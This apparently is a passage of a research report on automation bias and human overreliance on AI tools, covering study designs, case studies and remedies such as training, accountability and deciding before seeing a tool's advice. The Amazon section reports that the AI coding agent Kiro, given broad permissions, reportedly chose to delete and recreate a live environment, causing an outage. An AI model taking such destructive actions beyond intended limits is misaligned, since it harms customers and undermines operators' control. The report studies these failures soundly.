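
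### Studies that could separate the causes

The most direct way to measure the effect of load is to observe the same people under different loads. An experimenter could give each officer a busy fortnight and a quiet one, with known errors among the files, and count the misses in each. Half the officers should start with the busy fortnight, since people who have just learned to skim may keep skimming when they have time to read. Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure this way, having the same people judge images with and without a countdown.

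To measure personal differences, the experimenter would give different officers the same files, tool and deadline, then repeat the exercise weeks later to see whether the same officers did badly again. Even if the officers ranked in exactly the same order both times, the results would not show how everyone would perform under a lighter load.

A field trial could vary both. Suppose an insurer with 20 offices randomly chose ten to receive extra staff for three months, then swapped the groups. Within each office, it would assign files at random and plant errors in them, removing the errors before they could affect customers. A statistical method called a *multilevel model* could then estimate the effect of load, the lasting differences between offices and between people in the same office, and how much load's effect varied from person to person. The last estimate would show whether most officers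 were more like Ann or Ben.

The number of offices matters as much as the number of officers. Ten thousand officers in two offices would provide only one comparison between offices, and any other difference between the two could explain the result. An easier alternative is to study people who change jobs. If an officer who missed 20% of errors at one firm misses 70% soon after joining another, the new workplace is a likely cause, although people rarely change jobs at random and newcomers take time to learn.

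None of the studies in the earlier sections splits missed errors between people and workplaces in this way. The study by He and colleagues covered a single company, while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covered many organisations but measured reviewers' comments rather than the errors they missed. These studies therefore can't show that, say, 70% of overreliance is organisational, and if many reviewers are like Ben, no such percentage exists.

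### Patriot and AEGIS

Accident investigators can't assign people to conditions at random, but they can sometimes compare organisations that use similar technology differently. Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army used the Patriot missile-defence system with how the Navy used a similar system, AEGIS. With either system, a crew can identify an aircraft by hand or let the software do it, using information such as the aircraft's speed and its response to an electronic "friend or foe" query. Both systems can pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire automatically unless a person stops them.

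The similarity shows that the technology did not require the Army to use Patriot in automatic mode by default. Army guidance from 2002 justified the default partly by how little time crews have to respond to a ballistic missile. But the accidents differed in much more than training and doctrine.

| | Patriot, 2003 | AEGIS on the USS *Vincennes*, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Land war in Iraq | Ship already fighting Iranian vessels |
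| The system's identification | Wrong | Right |
| What operators did | Trusted the system, in some cases confirming a wrong identification | Reported a climbing airliner as a descending military aircraft |
| Earlier experience | Success in the 1991 Gulf War | One of the first ships with AEGIS; an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier |
| Other pressures | Very little time if the target was a ballistic missile | Intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend |

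AEGIS was right in the *Vincennes* disaster, so the case can't show whether Navy crews were better than Army crews at catching a system's mistakes. We would need to know how often each service's crews accepted wrong identifications and how often they rejected right ones. The comparison also leaves out any Army crew that caught Patriot's mistake in time, because no accident would have followed.

The evidence about training also has a timing problem, because the Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner. The manual warns that the identification equipment may fail, but it also tells crews to assume that an aircraft is hostile if time is short and they cannot get the correct response. Sailors could distrust their equipment, follow that advice and still shoot down an airliner.

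The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a series of human and machine failures. It criticised the displays and software as well as the operating philosophy and protocols. Army doctrine probably encouraged crews to trust the system, but we can't determine by how much from four accidents in two very different settings. Researchers could test this better by showing the same wrong identifications in a simulator to Patriot crews trained under each doctrine.

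### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

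The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was over 100 metres away and travelling at 45 miles an hour. The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The system would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision, because Uber relied on the operator to intervene. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

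The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber had disabled the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had also moved from two operators in each car to one, so Vasquez had no colleague to watch the road or tell her to put the phone away.

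Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. The court heard that she had been streaming a television programme (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

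The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, had instead emphasised the organisation's role. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture* reports that he described the conduct of both the operator and the driving system as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

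The criminal case and the NTSB's findings can both be right. A criminal court decides whether a defendant broke the law. The NTSB does not assign blame. It addressed its recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle administrators and Uber, all of which could change how companies test such cars. Its distinction between a "probable cause" and "contributing" factors doesn't measure their relative importance. If either an attentive operator or a better-protected car would have prevented the death, we can't divide the death into shares due to each cause, just as we couldn't divide Ben's errors.

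The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which suggests that other operators were at risk of it. But streaming a programme goes further than letting one's attention wander, so it is unclear whether most operators would have behaved as she did. Her car had a camera facing inwards, and similar recordings of other operators on uneventful trips could help to answer this. Her behaviour was normal for the job if many of them spent long periods on their phones, and unusual if nearly all of them watched the road. Even if it was unusual, Uber could still have done more to prevent it. Recordings from before and after the move to one operator would help to show how much that decision mattered.

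### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access for 13 hours to a tool for checking their costs. The Financial Times reported in February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes by itself, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Financial Express' *Amazon's AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report* also relayed that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

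Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual changes. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in this statement that Kiro had deleted anything.

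The phrase "user error" doesn't specify who made the mistake. According to Financial Express, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The engineer may have used those permissions carelessly, or whoever set them may have made the mistake. Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which changed how the work was organised even though Amazon had attributed the outage to a user. Adding this safeguard doesn't prove that its absence caused the outage.

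The two sides also disagreed about whether there was a second AWS outage. Financial Express quotes Amazon as saying that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if a second incident occurred but did not affect AWS customers.

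In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for a meeting about recent failures, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards.

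Somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, credits the Financial Times with discovering the deletion, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits CNBC. The reports don't establish whether the deletion removed an embarrassing finding or corrected a premature one.

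Amazon said that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let the engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have.

Even on this account, the engineer seems to have made a commission error. Whether it was overreliance depends on how easily the engineer could have checked the advice, which Amazon did not explain in its statement. The outdated wiki and the systems that let the error spread were conditions of the work, so Amazon's explanation includes organisational causes as well as the engineer's mistake.

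The reported sign-off rule is also in dispute. According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune these engineers did not need such approval. NDTV later relayed a Business Insider report that Amazon had begun a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 important systems, in which engineers needed two reviews before releasing a change. Treadwell may have proposed a rule for AI-assisted changes before Amazon adopted a general one for its most important systems, but that is a guess.

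The phrase "trend of incidents" could mislead readers even if the briefing note was accurate. If engineers used AI for half of all changes, AI-assisted changes would be involved in about half of the incidents even if AI did not make changes riskier, and the number of such incidents would rise as engineers used AI more. To find out whether AI-assisted changes are riskier, Amazon would have to compare incidents per thousand changes made with and without AI on similar systems. Financial Express reports that Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

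Staffing is another possible cause. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts. Amazon denied that the cuts were responsible for an increase in outages. The 16,000 job losses in January 2026 came too late to cause the December outage, but Roytburg reports about 14,000 others in October 2025. Amazon could compare teams that lost many engineers with similar teams that lost few.

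Management may also have encouraged engineers to depend on AI. Amazon reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools at least once a week (Jacobs, *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*). One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that they had essentially stopped reviewing code. By October 2026, Amazon had revised its guideline for software engineers to emphasise results over the choice of tools (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). The existence of the 80% target and one engineer's impression do not show that the target caused an outage.

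### Hindsight

Investigators already know which decision went wrong, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Suppose an inquiry into a wrong refusal finds that the customer's address did not match the insurer's records. If 200 of the files the officer handled that year had the same mismatch, and the tool was wrong about only four of them, the mismatch was a much weaker warning than it seems from this file alone, where she appears to have ignored an obvious problem.

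A reviewer may still be at fault after the inquiry allows for hindsight. Checking all 200 files at 12 minutes each would have taken 40 hours. If each of the four wrong refusals left a customer £5,000 short, the checks would have saved customers £20,000. They would have been worth making for the customers, but the inquiry can work this out only if it also counts the files in which nothing went wrong.

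A better way to judge the officer would be to mix the harmful file with ordinary ones and give them all to colleagues who don't know which is which, allowing no more than the usual time. This would replace the guess in the substitution test with a small experiment. Colleagues who suspect a test will probably be more careful than usual, so if most of them still miss the error, the case against the officer is weak.

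Comparing someone with a single person who did better can be unfair. Kahn and colleagues describe two crashes and one near-crash of the Boeing 737 Max involving new flight-control software. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed when it assessed the risk, so the near-crash is not proof that better pilots would have saved the other two aircraft. If a design is safe only when pilots respond in a particular way, there should be evidence that most pilots will respond that way.

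### Where inquiries stop

Investigators who work backwards from the harm first reach the last person who could have prevented it. That person's action happened shortly before the harm and is often recorded. The NTSB could time Vasquez's steering to a fiftieth of a second, but no such recording shows the effect of putting one operator in each car. Disciplining a reviewer also costs an employer less than hiring more staff.

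Statistics can preserve the same bias. Kahn and colleagues quote David Zipper, a transport researcher, on the widely repeated claim that human error alone causes 94% of American car crashes. Zipper objects that blaming road users this way implies that nobody else could have prevented the crashes. If every inquiry stops at the driver, the combined results will make drivers seem responsible for almost all crashes.

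The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches, for embezzlement because of faulty accounting software. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as automation bias because people accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong. The people who relied too much on the software were therefore those who blamed the sub-postmasters. Comparing branches should have made them suspicious, since one faulty system was a more likely explanation than hundreds of separate thefts.

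### Finding an organisational cause everywhere

Investigators can also be too quick to blame the organisation. Almost every workplace has some outdated guidance, a vacant post or overdue training. Investigators who look widely enough will therefore find an organisational weakness to blame for almost any error, including one made by a careless reviewer who approves everything despite a light caseload.

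Suppose investigators find outdated guidance in 18 of the 20 offices where a serious error occurred, and an audit of 100 offices without serious errors finds it in 90 of them. The rate is 90% in both groups, so these figures give no reason to think that the guidance caused the errors. The guidance may still be worth updating, but the investigators have not explained why the errors happened in those 20 offices rather than the others.

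Blaming an accident on "inadequate safety culture" can be as circular as blaming it on "complacency" if the accident is the main evidence for that culture. The NTSB partly avoided this by identifying specific failings at Uber, such as disabling the Volvo's safety systems and employing nobody with a background in safety management. It also ruled out several explanations, including fatigue, inexperience and mechanical faults. But investigators would have to look at companies whose test cars had not killed anyone to show that these failings distinguished Uber from safer companies.

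## Remedies addressed to the person: warnings, training and personal accountability

Even when working conditions largely cause an error, an employer may find it easier to try to change its reviewers than their work. It can let them see the tool fail, warn them about overreliance, make them answer for their decisions or hire more careful people. Of these remedies, letting people see the tool fail has the strongest experimental support, and hiring more careful people has the weakest.

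### Letting people see the tool fail

In the attentional model, people turn their attention back to checking when they notice a failure. A good tool rarely fails, but training can expose people to failures they would seldom see in normal use.

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this idea with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a part broke down, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but they also had two smaller tasks to do.

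In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people learned to use an automated diagnostic aid. Some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it might. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. About 21% of all participants still made a commission error by following a wrong diagnosis, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. That is five people, too few to show whether the training prevented any such errors.

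The 2012 experiment was larger, with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session, after training had ended. It then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after one earlier failure |
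|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing one failure cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure also looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. This difference lasted for the whole two hours, and the extra checking took no significant amount of time. The students' trust in the aid gradually recovered as it kept getting diagnoses right, but they went on checking.

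It is less clear how long the protection against errors lasts. After five correct diagnoses, six more students followed the wrong one in the group with no earlier failure than in the other group, but after 20 the difference was one student. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, though with so few errors they could easily have missed an effect. They also pointed out that habits of reliance usually develop over months or years in real work, which an afternoon in a laboratory can't reproduce.

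People who check more don't always notice more. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. If an insurer measured its training by how often officers opened the payment ledger, it would count officers who opened the ledger but could not recall what it showed as successes.

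People also seem to learn only about the kind of failure they have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the same simulation but had the aid miss alarms during training instead of giving wrong diagnoses. They warned all participants that the aid could fail, and half also experienced two missed alarms. In the test that followed, the aid stayed silent during two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

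At the first silent fault, 80% of those who had only been warned failed to notice the problem in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. By then the first group had also experienced a missed alarm, and one was apparently enough for them to learn what the second group had learned.

The training did not affect whether participants followed the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of them did. Bahner and colleagues noted that training with wrong diagnoses had the opposite effect, making people check the aid's diagnoses but not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. With only 23 people in the analysis, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the results of the two experiments are consistent. An insurer that showed its officers examples of wrong refusals might teach them to open the ledger, but they could still miss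 the reused photograph that the tool had failed to flag. The training would need to include both wrong refusals and problems the tool had missed.

### Warnings and explanations

Most of the people who missed the first fault that the aid failed to flag had heard shortly before that it might miss something. A general warning clearly offers weak protection, but a fuller explanation may work better.

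Skitka tested this in a second flight experiment with 144 students. Some worked alone and some in pairs, which made no difference to the number of errors. As before, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Each student received one of three kinds of training.

| Training | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
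| Told that they must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Ordering students to check, without an explanation, had no significant effect. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction, which did not help either. An employer that responds to an error by adding a reminder to every screen is therefore using a remedy that did not work in this study.

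None of the training reduced omission errors. This may be because people have to remember to check the gauges without any cue when the aid misses an event, whereas a wrong instruction appears on the screen and names a gauge they can check. Experiencing missed alarms did help people with such omissions in the Berlin simulation, which is another reason to train people through experience rather than explanation.

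The students who received the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, minutes after learning about this mistake. The experiment lasted one session, so it doesn't show how many they would have followed a month later. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, because her training reduced commission errors but came nowhere near eliminating them.

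A later experiment on hiring shows that a warning can change people's behaviour without improving their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to use an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. One group read that similar systems made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information.

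For the first job, the warned group opened about 15 pages of detail on the applicants' education, abilities and personality on average, compared with about eight in the control group. For the second, they spent about twice as long as the control group reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. But they chose no more of the suitable applicants. They averaged 4.39 out of five for both jobs, while the control group averaged 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second.

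The task may have been too easy for a warning to help much, since everyone was already choosing more than four of the five correctly. The warned group may also have checked the wrong material. For the second job, the only significant increases in checking were in the chatbot transcripts, but participants could discover the dashboard's errors only in the applicants' professional profiles. Only four of the 18 measures of checking differed significantly between the two groups, and for the first job the warned group spent less time than the control group on the main profile pages.

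The warned participants nevertheless rated their own decisions more highly, 4.26 out of five compared with 3.72. Part of this rating reflected their extra checking, since two of the four questions were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked. But a reviewer who feels surer of her decisions without making better ones may be less willing to let anyone else look at them.

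Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating such warnings regularly. Skitka's on-screen prompt failed, which suggests that repetition alone won't be enough. A more useful warning would tell the claims officer that the tool often misses payments by bank transfer and that the ledger shows them. She would then know which files to check and where to look.

General lessons about AI are a less certain remedy. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the people who relied on AI too much were those with moderate knowledge of it, so a short course might make a sceptical beginner overconfident. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it can't show how a course would change any one of them. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless depends on reviewers being aware of automation bias, as a later section explains.

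### Making people answer for their decisions

In Skitka's first flight experiment, the students who felt the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors. If sharing a task with a machine makes people feel less responsible for it, telling them they will have to answer for the result should make them check more.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in another flight simulation, published in 2000, by making people accountable for different things. According to Kupfer and colleagues, automation bias fell only when people were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The experimenters also found accountability difficult to study in a laboratory because participants expect to be evaluated anyway. This would make the groups more alike and hide part of any benefit.

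Kupfer and colleagues tried a version of this remedy in their hiring experiment, and it did not work. They told one group that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Afterwards, these participants agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. But according to the software's records, they had not checked it significantly more than the control group, and they chose no more of the suitable applicants.

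Kupfer and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that accountability improves performance when people answer for how they reach a decision but not when they answer for how it turns out. This doesn't fit the evidence very well, because their own participants expected questions about their reasoning, while the people in the 2000 experiment did better when they had to answer for accuracy. It may matter more that a paragraph about the law gave the students no reason to expect any consequences for themselves if they chose badly.

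Imposing accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported this association in both students and commercial pilots.

Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, which could explain the association between that feeling and fewer errors even if the feeling prevented none. The association alone therefore doesn't show that employers should cultivate a feeling of accountability. Suppose 20 careful pilots check 90% of the automation's actions and 20 less careful ones check 50%, whether or not they feel accountable. If 15 of the careful pilots and five of the others feel accountable, the pilots who feel accountable will check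 80% on average and the rest 60%. Yet making the rest feel accountable would not lead them to check more.

Checking could also have influenced the reports of accountability, since pilots who had checked a lot may have concluded that they must have felt accountable. The researchers noticed the association only after their planned comparison had failed, when they could look for many possible patterns in the data. The hiring experiment gives some further reason for doubt, because it raised people's reported sense of responsibility without a detectable increase in checking. With groups of about 30 people, however, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

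The 2000 experiment is better evidence, because the experimenters decided what each person was accountable for. Its practical implications are mainly for employers. A claims officer's manager decides whether to ask her how many files she closed or how many customers she wrongly refused. If that choice changes how most competent officers work, a wrong refusal has an organisational cause under the definitions used here, even though the remedy works by changing what the officer pays attention to. A firm that asks only about speed makes its staff accountable for speed, even if it also tells them to "take ownership" of their decisions.

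The effect of accountability also depends on whom people answer to. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people often work harder and decide better when they are more accountable, but that anticipating a third party's preferences can sometimes make their decisions worse. If the officer's manager dislikes paying claims, the officer may put her extra effort into justifying the tool's refusals.

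### Choosing more careful people

Since people given the same tool and task differ so much, an insurer might want to hire reviewers who are less prone to complacency. It would need a test that predicts how applicants will behave at work, and the existing questionnaires have not been shown to do this. Merritt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between questionnaire scores and what people said they would do, not what they did. None of the experiments described here used such a score to pick reviewers and then counted their errors.

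Even if the correlation with real behaviour were also 0.42, selecting applicants by questionnaire score would reduce missed errors only modestly. Suppose applicants would miss an average of 30% of the tool's errors, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 10 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the better-scoring half of the applicants would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the questionnaire. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.42 and by 10 points gives an improvement of about 3.4 points. The insurer would therefore turn away half of its applicants to reduce missed errors from 30% to about 27%.

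Some evidence also counts against the idea of a single complacent type. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the people who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had not missed more unreported faults than the others, or watched the system less closely when the aid reported nothing. Someone who trusts a tool when it reports no fault may still question its advice, so a single "complacency" score could mislead an employer about both tendencies.

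How people check while doing the job may be a better guide. In that experiment, participants who rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, which the aid had diagnosed correctly, compared with 49% for those who followed it. This measure records behaviour rather than attitudes, and the two groups differed on it before the aid made its error. But only about six people rejected the diagnosis, and the earlier checking took place in the same session. To test whether such checking predicts performance at work, an insurer could give job applicants an hour's work on old files, record which documents they open and compare this with the errors they miss in their first year.

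Applicants who know they are taking a test will probably be more careful than usual. The insurer would also have to watch for people who check well but reject too much, as Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters did with the perfect tool.

### When the workload and rewards stay the same

A common objection to all these remedies is that they leave reviewers with the same number of files and the same reasons to hurry. The acceptance rule shows why this matters. Suppose the officer in the earlier example had believed that the tool was 99% accurate, and a training course taught her that the true figure was 91%. Her belief would now be correct, but 91% is still above her threshold of 90%, so she would go on accepting the tool's answers and nothing would change for the customers.

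Training that makes checking easier can reduce overreliance. If the officer learned a quicker way to work out a claim, so that the effort fell from 0.5 to 0.3, her threshold would rise to 92% (0.95 − 0.3/10). The tool's accuracy would then be below her threshold, and she would start working out the claims herself, with no change in her pay or targets.

Training can also help reviewers make better use of limited time. The five reviewers had time to check only 150 of their 400 daily files and, choosing at random, found three of the eight errors. If they learn that half of the errors occur among the 50 files a day that involve a recent bank transfer, they can check all of those and 100 of the other 350, and find about five errors. A morning's training costs much less than hiring the nine additional reviewers needed to check every file.

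Personal remedies have other advantages. Unlike a better rota, a reviewer's knowledge of how such tools fail goes with her when she changes jobs. Personal habits also matter more for people who have nobody to catch their mistakes, such as a lawyer who practises alone or a doctor on a night shift in a small hospital. Better organisation may help them less than it would help a large insurer.

Because training is cheap, managers may also be tempted to rely on it. A manager can arrange a session in a week without admitting that the targets are too high. If an officer later approves a wrong refusal, the firm can use the attendance list to show that she had been told to check. But she may have had 79 other files to finish that day, and even well-trained colleagues who knew exactly where to look would have missed about three of the day's errors.

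## Changing how checking is organised: order of work, second reviewers, planted errors and staffing

When the insurer's officers open a file, the tool's recommendation is already on the screen. They review alone, rarely come across an error and decide for themselves which files to skim. An employer can change each of these without replacing the staff or the tool, but most of the changes take up reviewers' time, which is already short.

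### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

One change is to hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own decision. She then has to read the customer's papers, and she finds out when the tool disagrees with her. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step built into a task to interrupt a quick, habitual answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

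*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of holding back an AI's advice, with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

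When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The first group chose the right ingredient 8% of the time and the second group 27%. People working without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a simple delay.

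Across all the questions, the forcing designs barely changed accuracy. People using them picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that people using the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. The designs reduced overreliance but seem to have increased underreliance enough to offset most of the benefit.

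Participants also liked the more effective forcing designs slightly less, rating them 3.62 out of five on average compared with 3.78, though the difference was not statistically significant. They rated these designs as more complex, and participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and be less keen to use it. An employer that asks staff which version of a tool they prefer may therefore end up with the one that lets more errors through.

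Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The table gives their accuracy on the findings that experts were least likely to dispute.

| When the radiologists saw the AI's assessment | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
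|---|---|---|
| With the image | 96% | 62% |
| After a provisional diagnosis | 94% | 66% |

Deciding first made the radiologists agree with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. With so few radiologists, chance could explain differences this small.

Those who decided first changed their diagnosis in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The design therefore seems to have protected them from the AI's mistakes mainly by leading them to ignore it, and they rated the AI less useful than the other group did. The order made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI marked one of these, 67% of the first group's diagnoses and 65% of the second group's agreed with it, compared with 76% and 65% for less urgent findings. Fogliato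 and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results, but it fits the acceptance rule, since people with more at stake have more reason to do the work themselves.

A 2026 trial found no advantage in having doctors decide before they see an AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group gave theirs first, using their normal reference sources, and then saw the AI's. In both groups, the AI also compared the two analyses and commented on each diagnosis.

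Doctors scored 75% with their normal sources, 82% when they answered before using the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the doctors who answered first did revise their work. After they used the AI, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The written comparison may have given them reasons to change their minds, whereas the radiologists saw only a mark and a confidence figure.

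In the trial, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, it included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would have been relying partly on her own opinion. Software can avoid this by generating the AI's answer before it receives the doctor's. Six of the 43 doctors told to answer first also did not always follow the instructions, for instance pasting in the case without their own answers.

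Everett and colleagues measured average scores and did not plant wrong advice, so their trial provides little evidence about overreliance itself. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among people who do not enjoy hard thinking. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking an answer easier than solving the problem alone. A forced pause gives reviewers an opportunity to check an answer but does not make checking easier.

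Deciding first added no significant time in either professional study. The radiologists spent about 190 seconds on an image in both groups. But they had to read every image anyway, whereas a claims officer who skims most files would need the full 12 minutes to reach her own decision. That is a full check, and the five officers have time for only 150 a day. A 30-second wait is shorter, but over 400 files it adds up to 200 minutes, enough for about 17 full checks. If the insurer requires a first decision without allowing time for it, officers can click "refuse" at random and then change their answer if the tool's is different.

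### A second reviewer

Suppose each of two reviewers, working alone, misses 20% of the tool's errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. An employer that makes this calculation will expect a second reviewer to catch four-fifths of the errors the first one missed.

The calculation fails if the second reviewer relies on the first. Suppose she checks only half of the files properly because a colleague has already approved them. She misses every error in the half she skips and 20% of those in the other half, or 60% overall. Together they miss 20% of 60%, or 12%, which is three times the 4% the employer expected. If the first reviewer also skips half the files because he knows someone will check them later, they miss 60% of 60%, or 36%, compared with 20% for a single reviewer who knows that nobody else will check.

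Psychologists call this reduction in effort *social loafing*. In Dietlind Cymek's 2018 experiment on monitoring automation, people who shared the job with a partner checked less than people who did it alone. This needn't be laziness, because another check has less expected benefit when a colleague has probably caught the error already, and a reviewer with a full queue has good reason to spend the time elsewhere.

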